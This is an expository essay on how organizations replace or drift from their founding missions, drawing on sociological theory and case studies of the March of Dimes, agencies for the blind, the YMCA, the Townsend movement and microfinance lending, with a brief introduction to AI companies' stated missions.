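# How organizations replace missions that become too costly, and what protects the missions of AI companies

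## What it means for an organization to replace its goal

Mission substitution occurs when an organization replaces the goal it was founded to pursue with another. This can happen openly, through a vote or a new charter, or quietly, when the wording stays the same but its meaning changes. Sociologists have studied mission substitution since the early twentieth century, at first in socialist parties and government offices, and management scholars later studied it as "mission drift". It has become a practical question for artificial intelligence (AI) because some of the companies that build the most advanced systems began by publicly promising to make the technology benefit humanity, and building it has turned out to be extremely expensive.

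OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and has since changed its stated mission more than once. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Google DeepMind grew out of a London start-up that Google bought in 2014, and Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. All four are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, although companies define the term differently. A nonprofit has no owners. It may charge fees and earn a surplus, but it must spend the money on its stated purpose rather than pay it to investors. An ordinary company has shareholders, who can receive its profits and usually choose its directors.

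### Official and operative goals

Outsiders usually learn an organization's purpose from its charter or website, which can be a poor guide to what the organization does. Writing in the *American Sociological Review* in 1961, the American sociologist Charles Perrow proposed looking for organizations' goals in their operating policies. An organization's official goal is the purpose it states in public documents, and its operative goal is the purpose it pursues in practice, which can be inferred from its decisions and budgets.

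Kerr (1975), quoting Perrow, describes official goals as "purposely vague and general". They leave open which aim comes first when several compete. Kerr's example is the statement that all Americans are entitled to health care, which almost nobody objects to. An operative version would lose support because it would have to specify where the money comes from and which other goals would go unfunded. UNC's *SOCI110 Module 2*, a set of university course notes, lists legitimacy as the main purpose of official goals, while operative goals direct employees, guide decisions and supply the criteria for judging performance.

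The two kinds of goal can change at very different speeds. *Organizations*, a group of encyclopedia articles by Blau, Perrow and colleagues from 1968, describes a general hospital in which control passed from the trustees to the doctors and then to the administrators. The hospital's official statements changed only gradually, but its effective policies changed a good deal. It shifted its emphasis from poor Jewish patients to middle-class Jews and gentiles, gave research more weight relative to teaching, and developed programs that competed with non-Jewish hospitals, which it had previously avoided.

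### How means become ends

Goal displacement occurs when people come to pursue means, such as rules, revenue or survival, as ends in themselves. *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from Robert Michels's 1911 book on political parties, begins with the safeguards that workers' movements had built against their own leaders. In the early days of the Italian farm workers' movement, a league's chief needed four-fifths of the votes to be elected. A representative could not open wage negotiations without written authorization signed by every member, and any member could inspect the accounts at any time. Some English trade unions chose their delegates by lot.

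These safeguards failed as the work became harder. Delegates needed legal knowledge and a talent for speaking, so the movements began to train specialists, who drew salaries. From 1906 a party school in Berlin prepared people for office in the German socialist party and the unions. Ordinary members could no longer follow their officials' work in detail and had to rely on summary reports. Formally, the leader was still an employee who took instructions from the members, but Michels thought that the members' control had become fictitious in large organizations.

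Independent leaders could still pursue the original goal. But in Blau and colleagues' summary of Michels, leaders believe that carrying out the radical program requires a strong organization. They therefore protect the organization against conservative attack, even if that means replacing the radical program with a moderate one that powerful opponents will tolerate. In this account, no one has to be corrupt. Leaders can defend each concession as a way to preserve the only organization that could achieve the goal, but after enough concessions they are no longer pursuing it.

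Michels called this tendency towards rule by a few an "iron law", which was too strong, because an organization's internal structure can evidently slow it. The International Typographical Union, a printers' union, kept a working two-party system that prevented any group of officials from entrenching itself. *Union Democracy*, a study of the union, gives much of the credit to the union's strong local branches and its many semi-independent clubs, which trained new leaders and gave the opposition a base.

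Merton's *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957) describes a similar shift among officials, with rules taking the place of the party. A bureaucracy needs reliable conduct, so it demands strict devotion to its regulations. Officials who live by the regulations come to treat them as absolutes and lose sight of their purposes. In Merton's words, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value." These officials adapt badly to cases that the rule-makers did not foresee, so habits that generally make the office efficient make it inefficient in those cases. Pensions, rising salaries and promotion by seniority reinforce these habits by rewarding conformity.

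Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. In 1927 Balchen declared that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years' continuous residence. The naturalization bureau held that the Antarctic expedition had interrupted his residence, although he had travelled on an American-flagged ship to a base, Little America, on land to which the United States had a claim. The bureau explained that treating the base as American soil would have intruded on a question of international law.

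Perrow thought that many published examples of goal displacement come from inflexible or inefficient means rather than changed goals, and that many organizations would fall into disorder if employees could discard the rules whenever they thought the purpose required it. Balchen's case arguably fits that description, since the bureau still existed to naturalize people who qualified but applied one rule badly. Michels's party leaders had moved further, because their goal itself had changed.

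### Three triggers

An organization may replace its goal because it has achieved that goal, because the goal has proved unattainable, or because pursuing it requires more than the organization can or will give.

Sociologists use the term goal succession when an organization deliberately adopts a new goal after its old one is achieved or becomes unattainable. For example, a society that campaigned for a bridge across a river might still have members, an office and money when the bridge opens, and start to campaign for cycle paths. A trust set up to save a species of fish that lives in a single lake might turn to protecting the lake's birds after the last fish dies.

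Rising costs can gradually change an organization's goal while its stated mission stays the same. Suppose a school opens to teach poor children for free. Teachers' pay rises faster than donations, so the school admits a few fee-paying pupils to cover the gap. Ten years later, fee-paying pupils fill nine in ten places, but the prospectus still describes the school as open to every child.

In this last case the original need remains, because the poor children still have no school. The opening of a bridge or the extinction of a fish is also a public fact, and the people in charge lose little by admitting it. Whether a goal has become too expensive is a judgment about how much more the organization could raise and what else it could give up, and outsiders can seldom check it. Announcing that judgment may drive away the donors and staff who came for the goal. An organization under financial pressure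 therefore has a reason to keep the wording of its mission and let the meaning change.

The pressure to replace a goal can be political rather than financial. The Tennessee Valley Authority, an American federal agency whose work included flood control, fertilizer production and public electricity, also aimed to help farmers. According to Blau and colleagues, who draw on a 1949 study by the sociologist Philip Selznick, the agency needed political support for public electricity and won it by channeling help to relatively well-off farmers and away from needy ones. It kept helping farmers throughout, but the farmers it helped were those whose support it needed.

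None of the triggers makes replacement inevitable. The leaders of the Townsend organization, an American group that promoted the interests of older people, accepted a change from political action to recreation because insisting on ideological purity would have weakened an already dying group. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union faced a comparable choice after its brief victory, the prohibition of alcohol, ended in a heavy defeat. It could have revived its earlier, broader welfare goals but did not. In Perrow's reading, the union put its principles ahead of growth and even survival, and it appeared to be dying as a result.

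### Whether mission drift is harmful

*Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) defines mission drift as a perceived gap between an organization's actions and its image, meaning what outsiders take to be central and distinctive about it. Drift in this sense depends on what outsiders perceive, so the hospital's change of patients would not have counted until someone outside noticed it, and an organization that has kept its goal can still be accused of drift.

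Accusations of mission drift are common in microfinance, the business of lending small sums to poor people. Muhammad Yunus, the Nobel laureate, used the phrase in 2011 to criticize lenders who seemed to be turning towards profit. Researchers have measured drift by the size of loans, because they assume larger loans go to wealthier clients. Most writers have treated drift as a failure, but Grimes and colleagues argue that an organization that never departs from its past conduct may stop suiting the world around it, since organizations face several values, many of them incompatible and all of them liable to change. Blockbuster, the video rental chain, for example, began to recognize in 1999 that viewing habits were changing but did not launch an online DVD rental service until 2004.

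In one theory, audiences separately judge a departure from an organization's mission by its authenticity (whether the organization still seems to be what it claimed to be) and its responsiveness (whether it seems to be keeping up with its surroundings). A departure looks more authentic when leaders have visibly planned it than when employees drift into it separately. Google's official mission was to organize the world's information, but observers generally saw its moves into robotics and biotechnology as deliberate additions. A change to the core of the business looks more responsive than a small change to peripheral activities.

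The theory also predicts that organizations with very little discretion over their resources, and organizations with a large surplus, are more likely to change their core activities than those with roughly what they need. Organizations with little discretion yield to their funders, and those with a surplus spend it with less discipline. If that is right, a large influx of investment can weaken a mission, as a shortage can. The article supports this proposition with earlier research and examples but does not test it.

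Grimes (2019), writing in the American financial newspaper *Barron's*, called the belief that new directions damage a company "lazy and often false" and added that drift need not be undesirable from an investor's perspective. The reference to investors matters because the benefits in this argument go mostly to the organization. The main benefit is survival, which is also what Michels's party leaders secured when they gave up their program. An adaptation can be excellent for investors and employees without helping the people the organization was meant to help.

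Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, argue that the theory wrongly assumes an organization has one clear mission that everyone accepts, when almost all organizations have several objectives. They distinguish singular missions from segregated and integrated ones. An organization with segregated missions pursues them in different units, as when some employees of a social enterprise look after clients and others look after revenue. These groups can then disagree about whether a decision is faithful to the mission. An organization with integrated missions tries to combine its aims into a whole, and observers may have no agreed standard for judging whether it has drifted. For example, a nanotechnology start-up that puts more effort into basic research may be neglecting its commercial aim or investing in it.

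The three critics also reverse some of the predictions. Where an organization has several missions, groups with conflicting values may protect them, because each group stops the others from taking over. Planning a change may make its consequences worse, because audiences tend to punish a deliberate breach of expectations more harshly than an accidental one. The critics also ask what separates drift from ordinary strategic change if planned changes count as drift. Earlier writers had reserved the word for slow, unintended change that people often recognize only in retrospect.

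Grimes, Williams and Zhao replied in *Beyond hybridity* that their article had already dealt with the main criticism. They argue that the critics rely on research about "hybrid" organizations, which often separates organizations with one purpose from those with two or more, whereas the article treats conflicting values as a condition of all organizations. The 2019 article does say that most if not all organizations face several values at once. In practice, though, the critics are still right that anyone who calls a change drift first has to say which aim has lost priority, and for whom.

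### Telling a new goal from a new means

Another difficulty, which Perrow recognized, is that the distinction between means and ends is relative, because anyone can redescribe a goal as a means to some larger goal. If the larger goal is broad enough, any change of goal can be described as a change of means. When the American polio foundation took on other diseases, for instance, an observer could call that a new goal, or could say that the goal had always been medical research, or the preservation of the foundation itself, and that "only the means had changed."

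Two questions help show whether an organization has replaced its goal. Would the people its founders intended to benefit still be served? Would any outcome still count as failure? If the answer to both is yes, the organization has probably changed only its means, like a free school that sells its building and teaches the same children in rented rooms. If those people are no longer served, then even if its documents have barely changed, the organization has replaced its mission, as the hospital did when it moved away from poor patients. If no outcome would count as failure, the stated purpose is no longer a goal. For example, the fee-charging school could say that its purpose is to widen opportunity, but almost any school could be said to do that.

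The questions also help with contested cases. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues report that Yunus's criticism of microfinance receded once lenders argued that they needed public capital to reach enough poor borrowers. That is a claim about means, and it can be checked by seeing whether the number of poor borrowers rises after the capital arrives. A lender who is serious about the argument should be able to say in advance what number would be disappointing.

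The test is weaker when the founders described their beneficiaries vaguely. Almost any product helps somebody, so an organization that exists to benefit humanity can nearly always point to people it serves, and the test then depends mostly on the question about failure. The test also doesn't settle whether replacing the goal was wrong. The bridge society clearly replaced its goal, but the only person with an obvious complaint is a donor who gave money for a bridge and has no interest in cycling.

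## The March of Dimes after the polio vaccine

The polio foundation in Perrow's example was the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, now the March of Dimes. President Franklin Roosevelt, whom polio had left unable to walk, created it in January 1938. Within about twenty years, a vaccine it funded had brought polio under control, and the Foundation then took up other diseases. This made it a standard example of goal succession. During the same few years, it also stopped paying for the care of people who already had polio. Accounts often merge these two changes, although they had different causes and affected different people.

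Roosevelt had given the Foundation several jobs. In an announcement that The President's Birthday Magazine reprinted in *The Dawn Of The National Foundation For Infantile Paralysis* (1938), he said it would "lead, direct and unify the fight on every phase of this sickness". This included research into prevention, better diagnosis and early treatment, and help for the "hundreds of thousands" whom polio had already disabled. One of the chief aims was to find ways for these people to become economically independent. A vaccine could complete the work on prevention, but it could not help people who were already paralyzed.

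Basil O'Connor, Roosevelt's friend and former law partner, led the Foundation for more than thirty years. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008), a case study based on the organization's archives, reports that he built a network of 3,100 county chapters and relied on small gifts from tens of millions of Americans rather than large donors. The March of Dimes was originally the name of the annual fundraising campaign. Chapters used the money to pay patients' bills. *You Can Spare a Dime*, a newspaper appeal from before the vaccine, put the cost of treating one patient at $35 a day and repeated the Foundation's pledge that nobody with polio would have to go untreated for lack of money.

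### Planning for success

In 1951 Jonas Salk, one of the Foundation's grantees, began developing a polio vaccine. O'Connor compared himself to the head of General Motors learning that his car was about to become obsolete. He asked Melvin Glasser, a former colleague from the American Red Cross, to be "in charge of worrying" about the future. Glasser, who joined the staff in 1953, told O'Connor that hundreds of American organizations had changed their function, but none had first studied what the public would support and then which needs were unmet.

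In early 1954, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, Glasser enlisted two research groups. Gallup asked a representative national sample of 2,000 people what they knew about the Foundation, which other health problems they considered important, and how much they might support work on those problems. It also surveyed chapter leaders and volunteers. Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public to find out why they supported the Foundation and how loyal they were to it.

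The results encouraged O'Connor. They indicated that the Foundation was the strongest voluntary health organization in the country and could probably expand into other fields if it kept its middle-class core of volunteers and its local chapters under a national headquarters. But the question about other diseases was hypothetical. Polio was still a danger in 1954, and people could say that they might support something else later without committing themselves to it.

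Talking publicly about the future was also risky. In *O'Connor Says Polio Victory Still in Future*, a newspaper report from one of the annual campaigns, O'Connor complained that readers had misunderstood an interview about what the Foundation might do after polio. Some had concluded that polio was already beaten, while the campaign was desperately short of money.

### Choosing the next disease

Glasser drew up 28 criteria for judging proposals. Two of the essential criteria were that the new program be broader than the polio program and that the problem threaten people in every region and social class. Glasser then compiled statistics on disease and disability, especially on problems that national agencies were neglecting. He found 16 areas that urgently needed attention, including birth defects, alcoholism and juvenile delinquency.

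The work slowed for 18 months while Glasser helped direct the national field trial of the vaccine. On April 12, 1955, the Foundation learned that the vaccine was safe and effective. U.S. polio cases fell from an average of 38,700 a year in 1950–1954 to 5,500 in 1957, according to the Lasker Foundation's *O'Connor, Basil*.

Glasser shortlisted geriatrics, mental health, arthritis and birth defects. In November 1956 he met O'Connor, executive director Raymond Barrows and medical director Thomas Rivers in the Bahamas to choose from the list.

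Glasser considered ageing a huge public health concern, but Rivers feared that the public would associate the Foundation only with old age. O'Connor thought that people would see geriatrics as welfare, that it would not interest the chapters and that it offered no clear path for research.

The leaders had similar objections to mental health. The Foundation could apply very little of its research to mental illness, and the leaders expected the stigma to make fundraising difficult. Nobody knew enough about promoting mental health to give volunteers meaningful work. The leaders also wondered whether staff would be satisfied working with patients who might take years to recover or might never recover.

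Arthritis and birth defects looked more like polio because they disabled children and called for similar rehabilitation. Rivers also told the others that a virus might cause arthritis.

Several of these criteria served the public. Looking for serious problems that other agencies neglected sent money where it was scarce. Preferring problems that research might solve, in fields the Foundation understood, made the money more likely to achieve something. Other criteria, such as public image, the chapters' interest, staff satisfaction and ease of fundraising, mainly served the organization. Glasser's stated reason for requiring that a problem threaten everyone was that such a problem suited "the strategy of the small gift and the broad base", though the requirement sounds like a measure of public need. It would have excluded a disease confined to one poor region, even though people there might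 have needed the Foundation more.

It was reasonable for the Foundation to consider fundraising and volunteers, since it could not help anyone without them. But when the greatest need was not the best fit for the organization, the Foundation seems to have chosen fit. In an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006), Mary Lasker, a campaigner for medical research, recalled that on the day of the vaccine announcement, O'Connor called mental health the greatest single problem facing Americans and said the Foundation was considering it. She urged him to take it up and thought it "a great shame" that he did not.

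The choice of arthritis also conflicted with the search for neglected problems, because a national charity, the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation, already existed. Its officials proposed a merger, but its chapters voted against it and asked O'Connor to stay out of the field for a year while the two organizations talked. He refused, arguing that there was plenty left to do and that diseases were not "the personal property of individual organizations".

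### The "flexible force"

On July 22, 1958, O'Connor announced the new program at the Waldorf-Astoria in New York and shortened the organization's name to the National Foundation. The foundation was to be a force in medical research, patient care and professional education, "flexible enough to meet new health problems as they arise". It would continue its work on polio and add research on arthritis, birth defects, other viral diseases and disorders of the central nervous system. It would also help pay for the care of children with rheumatoid arthritis and certain birth defects.

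Birth defects were one item on a list in the mission announced that day in 1958, and the idea of a flexible force did not limit what else the Foundation might take on. The March of Dimes's own published history, however, describes that mission as the prevention of birth defects.

The Foundation presented arthritis, birth defects and polio as the "three faces of crippling", but the public was not persuaded. People thought of arthritis as an inevitable part of old age, and they knew little about birth defects because families usually kept affected children at home or in institutions. Contributions had peaked at more than $64 million in 1954. They fell sharply after the vaccine succeeded and kept falling for ten years. By 1958 the Foundation's revenue was $35 million. Contributions did not return to their 1954 level until the 1980s. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the recovery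 took even longer in real terms.

Baghdady and Maddock put much of the blame on the breadth of the new mission. They conclude that a replacement mission must be as compelling, focused and easy to understand as the original. The timing only partly supports them. Donations started to fall about three years before O'Connor announced the broad "flexible force" mission, so it cannot have started the decline, although it failed to stop it. The decline probably began because donors thought the job was done. O'Connor himself observed that income had fallen in parallel with polio.

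The Foundation narrowed its mission in stages. In 1963 the American Rheumatism Association, the parent body of the rival arthritis charity, opened talks because it worried about public confusion and duplicated expense. O'Connor agreed to give up his arthritis program if a suitable agency could take over the work. The following year the rival charity became the Arthritis Foundation, with O'Connor's own director of medical care, William Clark, as its president. Polio was by then a minor public health problem, with fewer than 1,000 new cases in the country by 1962, as Time reports, so birth defects were the Foundation's remaining cause.

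In 1965 contributions rose for the first time in a decade. The narrower mission probably helped, but other things had also changed, and nobody can say how much of the recovery came from each. Virginia Apgar, the anesthesiologist who devised the standard score for assessing newborn babies, had been travelling the country to explain birth defects to the public. By late 1964 the Foundation was supporting 51 birth defects centers in hospitals, which showed donors and volunteers what their money paid for. It had also begun to train its volunteers for the new work.

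A narrower mission also made failure easier to see than the goal of being a flexible force, which set no target to miss. In 2003 the March of Dimes began a campaign against premature birth that aimed to cut the rate by at least 15 percent by 2010. The rate kept rising, and the organization extended the campaign to 2020.

### The promise to polio patients

The Foundation ended its work on polio prevention because the work had succeeded, but it ended its pledge to pay for patients' care because of the cost, which had been a problem well before the vaccine. *The March of Polio is Out-Pacing the March of Dimes*, a campaign notice, reported that the Foundation had gone into debt in each of the previous four years. In 1951 it ran up about $5 million of debt while helping 67,800 patients, about 45,000 of whom had fallen ill in earlier years. A child paralyzed in one epidemic could need braces, surgery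 or a ventilator long afterwards, so each new epidemic added to the number of patients who needed help.

People gave to the March of Dimes mainly because they feared new polio cases, but most of the patients it supported had been infected in earlier years. While polio was spreading, that fear brought in enough money, or nearly enough, to pay for their care. After the vaccine, income fell along with new infections, but the people already paralyzed still needed care. By 1959, chapters in half of the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for polio patients' bills.

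The National Foundation was still promising long-term care to polio patients shortly before it broke that promise. *Toward Greater Victories*, a newspaper article about the 1959 fundraising drive, reported the Foundation's assurance that the March of Dimes would provide care for as long as polio patients needed it. That May, the *NF New Patient Aid Policy* (1959) restricted most help to the first two years after a patient fell ill. Patients under 19 and those with the most severe paralysis could receive help for longer, but only if a doctor certified that further treatment would reduce or prevent disability or make them more independent. The policy capped payments for home attendants at $200 a month and stopped them after two years. It also barred chapters from paying doctors' fees or repairing worn braces.

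The policy's opening sentence stated that the Foundation "has not changed its concept on serving the patient with a disability". The policy presented the cuts as a way to put resources where they could best serve everyone covered by the expanded program. In 1960 O'Connor ended the commitment to finance polio patients' care. Many volunteers found this wrenching, and many chapters still thought of themselves as part of "the Polio Foundation".

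Polio survivors who could not breathe unaided had the most to lose. The Foundation had set up regional centers that taught them to live at home with ventilators and paid attendants. Gini Laurie, who volunteered at one of these centers, describes the results in *Polio Survivors Prove The Value Of Home Care Services*. At Rancho Los Amigos, a hospital in Los Angeles County, home care cost $10 a day compared with $37 in hospital, and 152 of 158 patients went home. By January 1959, 1,271 of the country's 1,756 polio survivors who depended on ventilators lived at home. The Foundation estimated that 40 percent of those at home would otherwise have spent the rest of their lives in institutions.

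The Foundation cut back a program that was successful and much cheaper than the alternative. According to Laurie, the program had become too costly for a voluntary organization once the public lost interest in polio. The Toomey Gazette's *An Editorial* (1959), written by and for polio survivors, thanked the American people for their gifts and said that many patients "must plead for time" until they could support themselves.

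Headley (1997), who directed an organization for polio survivors, recalls the panic when payments for attendants suddenly stopped. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs, did not yet exist, so survivors turned to welfare, churches and relatives. A letter-writing campaign for national attendant care failed, although California passed its own law. According to Laurie, remarkably few survivors ended up in nursing homes. The survivors and the people around them deserve most of the credit for that.

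Whether the Foundation could afford its pledge depends on what else it wanted to pay for. In the year it ended the payments, O'Connor required chapters to send 25 percent of their net campaign income to a new research fund. He also committed the Foundation to helping build and run the Salk Institute, a biological research center in California. The hospital debt was about a fifth of the Foundation's 1958 revenue, and O'Connor cleared it over several years by moving money from chapters with surpluses to those with deficits. The Foundation evidently could not afford both the pledge and the new program. It might have kept the pledge for longer by giving up the program, but it would then have had to ask for donations for a disease that most people believed was over.

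The test in the previous section gives different results for the two changes. The research was meant to help children who might have caught polio, and the vaccine gave them what the founders had wanted. The founders also meant to help people who were already paralyzed, whom Roosevelt had named explicitly, and these people still needed help when the Foundation turned to other patients.

### Why the volunteers could accept a new goal

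The sociologist David Sills studied the Foundation while the vaccine was ending polio as a major threat, and published the results in 1957 as *The Volunteers*. He predicted that the Foundation would adjust successfully because its volunteers had already turned it into "something other than a special purpose association". Its official goal was still to fight polio, but for many volunteers it had become something broader. Its leaders seem to have seen this too, since they looked for a new problem that would suit the volunteers' idea of a "citizen army against disease", which wasn't limited to polio.

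Banton and Sills's encyclopedia article *Voluntary Associations* draws on Sills's book for two further points that help to explain the result. Most people join an association only after someone urges or invites them to, so their attachment to it need not begin with the cause. Members also tend to become inactive when they have no concrete tasks. If so, the worry that mental health would leave volunteers with nothing to do had some basis. The hospital centers for birth defects and arthritis later gave the chapters something tangible to support, and hundreds of chapters pooled scarce funds to help establish the centers.

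Sills wrote that his prediction had proved correct, because in 1967 the Foundation was still a successful health association. The Foundation did survive, but his explanation fits the years in between less well. More volunteers than expected left when headquarters merged chapters to save money, and the public was more attached to polio as a cause than the surveys had suggested. The volunteers' broader view of their work made a new goal possible, but the change was still difficult.

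Sills's measure of success also omits effects on the people an organization serves, such as a polio patient who had lost an attendant. His article compares four other associations that had to adapt, and counts the Red Cross and the YMCA as successes and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union and the Townsend organization as failures. It mostly lists consequences for membership, recruitment, influence and fundraising. Sills warned that four case studies could not establish when associations adapt. Even with more cases, his measure would show only whether an organization lasted.

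### Whether the Foundation should have closed

O'Connor thought it would be "a criminal disservice to the American people" to shut down an organization with the Foundation's experience, talent, popularity, community ties and scientific knowledge. Joseph Maciariello argues instead, in the Drucker Institute's *Joe's Journal*, that managers should disband an organization once it has fulfilled its mission and resist the temptation to do good in fields where others are stronger. In his view, the March of Dimes became much less visible and now attracts only a tiny share of charitable donations, while institutions such as Children's Hospital of Los Angeles do similar work more effectively. He asks whether keeping it going wasted society's resources.

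O'Connor was right about some of the assets he listed. The Foundation knew how to run a research program, and its chapters could raise money for hospital centers in places that had none. But he was wrong about its popularity, which came largely from the fight against polio and did not carry over to its later work. Some of the assets could also have survived the Foundation's closing. Scientists, doctors and volunteers could have moved to other organizations, as Clark eventually did, and donors could have given to other charities. To argue that closing would have been a waste, O'Connor needed to show that these people and this money would have achieved less elsewhere, but his plan for arthritis duplicated the work of an existing charity.

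Maciariello's case has a similar gap, since he gives no figures for the effectiveness of the March of Dimes or of the hospitals he prefers. His criticism is also weaker because the Foundation depended on annual appeals rather than a large endowment given for polio. Donors who thought its work was finished could stop giving, and many did. It survived on a smaller income until it found another purpose that people would fund. By 2008 its revenue was more than $244 million, although that is better evidence of successful fundraising than of improvements in babies' health.

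It is hard to deny that self-preservation was a motive, since the leaders asked whether the organization had to go out of business before they asked which disease most needed attention. That does not make the result bad, because birth defects were a serious and neglected problem. O'Connor also gave up the arthritis program when a better home for it appeared, which a leader interested only in size would not have done.

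Both arguments, however, depend on the assumption that the Foundation's work on polio was finished. Maciariello's rule applies when a mission is fulfilled, and in 1955 the Foundation had not fulfilled the part of its mission that concerned people with paralysis. Closing then would have ended their payments about five years earlier, unless the Foundation had first set aside money for them.

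## How dependence on income redirects an organization

The March of Dimes depended on annual appeals, so its donors could shrink it by losing interest in polio. Most organizations with a social purpose face a similar problem, because the people they help usually cannot pay. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the American management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out the theory of resource dependence, which holds that outsiders who control what an organization needs can shape how it behaves. An outsider has more influence when the resource is more important, easier for the outsider to withhold and harder to find elsewhere. A charity that gets most of its budget from one ministry is therefore in a weaker position than one that gets the same budget from ten thousand small donors, even if the ministry never gives an order.

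An organization that depends on outside income can gradually replace its mission. The mission does not pay for itself, so the organization finds someone to cover the shortfall, such as a government, a wealthy donor or a paying customer. Activities that please the payer bring in money and grow, while others stay small or end. Managers hire people who are good at the growing activities, many of whom never knew the organization when it did anything else. Eventually the managers restate the organization's purpose to match what it now does.

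The last step does not require new wording. Leaders can present a new goal as a new means to the old one, as the management scholar Mark Moore observed (quoted in Berlan 2013, *Taking Nonprofits at Their Word*).

Some people in charities admit to the earlier steps. *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions* (Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson, 2014) cites a 1998 survey by Kelly in which nearly a quarter of respondents said they had altered priorities or goals to obtain a particular contribution. That is a large share, but a charity can adjust one program for one donor without replacing its mission. Older case studies followed organizations long enough to show the cumulative effect of such adjustments.

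### Workshops for the blind

Blind people made brooms and other simple goods in sheltered workshops. According to a history published by the American Foundation for the Blind, leaders in the field disagreed sharply in the 1920s about whether the workshops should train people for jobs in ordinary industry, support themselves as factories, or give work to people who would never be able to earn a full living.

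The sociologist Robert Scott argued in *The Factory as a Social Service Organization* (1967) that the need to sell goods pushed sheltered workshops for blind people towards becoming factories. A factory needs fast, reliable workers, and these were the blind people most likely to succeed in outside jobs. The workshops therefore had a reason to keep the people they could have placed elsewhere, and little use for slower workers, who needed sheltered work more.

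In *The Making of Blind Men* (1969), Scott found a similar pattern across the country's 800 or so organizations and programs for blind people, which together spent nearly $470 million a year. Private agencies raised much of their money from the sighted public, and their posters usually showed healthy, attractive young people. Donors came to expect results in education and employment, so agencies looked for clients who could achieve them. Most blind people could not, because they were old, had other disabilities or had little prospect of a job.

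This left many agencies competing for few clients. In New York City, 22 organizations offered rehabilitation and job services to an estimated 12,000 blind people of working age, and nine offered educational and social services to about 1,850 blind children. Some agencies poached clients from others. Agencies were reluctant to let a suitable client go, and might provide a job in their own workshops, free recreation and sometimes a home. Scott interviewed a successful radio writer who had lost his sight as a young man and whose employer was holding his job for him. Counselors at a large agency told him he was being unrealistic and offered him work making brooms.

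The staff had their own reasons to protect this arrangement. Many had no formal training and had risen through experience at one agency, so they could not have found comparable pay or authority elsewhere. Scott thought they often had to favor policies that kept the agency open, even when those policies harmed clients.

Scott also saw an agency's beliefs change with its funding. The director of programs at a large agency showed him a written statement of its philosophy, which said the agency had always believed that newly blinded people had a deep need to regain their confidence. A special program met this need. Someone had pencilled in the margin, "We don't believe this anymore." Scott learned that the program's benefactor had withdrawn support.

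Scott relied mostly on interviews and on watching agencies at work, which gives him strong evidence of how they operated. His claim that agencies which tried to return clients to ordinary life had the worst financial problems is weaker, because he gives no figures for it. He also offers another explanation for why agencies preferred younger clients. In the nineteenth century, industrial accidents and infections at birth caused much of the blindness in the United States, and relatively few people lived to old age. Most blind people then were children or adults of working age, so education and jobs were sensible priorities. Some agencies may have kept those priorities as the blind population aged, but that would not explain why they discouraged capable people from leaving.

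### Paying members and paying customers

While the workshops and agencies depended on buyers and donors, the Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA) came to depend on the people who used its services. It began as an evangelical movement for young men in growing cities, and full membership in the United States was at first limited to members of evangelical churches. Between 1860 and about 1900, many local associations argued over how much to emphasize physical training and evangelism, and formal religious programs declined. Over time, the associations also admitted Catholics, Jews and women. The YMCA replaced the conversion of young Protestant men with general recreation, classes and lodging for a broad paying public.

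No single member could dictate to the YMCA, but an association that relied on fees had to offer what enough people would pay for. Little prevented it from changing its programs to do so. Each local association had considerable freedom to adapt, and its secretary, the chief paid official, depended on a local board and usually had no strongly developed doctrine to defend. The associations also described their goal broadly as developing character, which both a swimming class and a bookkeeping course arguably do.

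The YMCA's change is probably the most defensible of the older cases, because fees are evidence of what people want, and members presumably preferred a YMCA with a swimming pool to one without. But fees reflect only the wishes of people who can pay them, and the founders had not set out to give young men what they wanted.

The Townsend organization, whose leaders accepted a change from politics to recreation, had lost most of its supporters before it turned to customers. Francis Townsend, a California doctor, proposed in 1933 that the government pay $200 a month to every retired person over 60, on the condition that they spend it within the month. A mass movement formed to support the plan. Then the Social Security Act of 1935 gave older Americans a more modest pension system, and the Depression ended. By the early 1950s, the organization's membership had fallen by more than 95 percent.

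Sheldon Messinger's *Organizational Transformation* (1955) describes how the remaining leaders raised money. The movement had long sold goods that carried its name, partly to advertise the pension plan. As contributions dwindled, it promoted products such as vitamins on their own merits and stopped mentioning the plan in its sales message. Local clubs, which had met to discuss the plan and press politicians to adopt it, held card games and dances to attract people with no interest in pensions. Messinger concluded that the leaders had shifted from pursuing the movement's aims to maintaining the organization.

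Dependence on income can explain only part of the movement's change. Its cause had weakened before its finances did, and even with secure funding, it might still have struggled to recruit people to a plan that Congress had passed over. Selling vitamins kept an office open after most of the reason for it had gone, whereas the need behind the workshops was as great as ever.

### Whether microfinance lenders left the poor

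Microfinance allows a better test, because hundreds of lenders with a similar purpose publish comparable accounts. A loan officer may spend as much time arranging and collecting a $100 loan as a $1,000 one, so the smaller loan costs about ten times as much per dollar lent. A lender that has to cover its costs can raise interest rates, find cheaper methods or make larger loans, which usually go to better-off clients.

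Compartamos, a Mexican lender, started in 1990 as a charity that lent to poor women and later became a bank. In April 2007 its owners, who included the American nonprofit ACCION and private investors, sold 30 percent of its shares to the public for more than $400 million. They kept the proceeds, so the sale itself raised no money for new loans. Borrowers were paying roughly 100 percent a year in interest and tax. Muhammad Yunus was among the bank's critics. Its defenders replied that such profits would attract more capital and competition, which would eventually lower rates.

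The typical Compartamos loan was still only a few hundred dollars, so by that measure the bank still served the poor. Its critics objected to how much it charged borrowers and how much of that went to shareholders. Studies that rely on loan size cannot detect a change in either.

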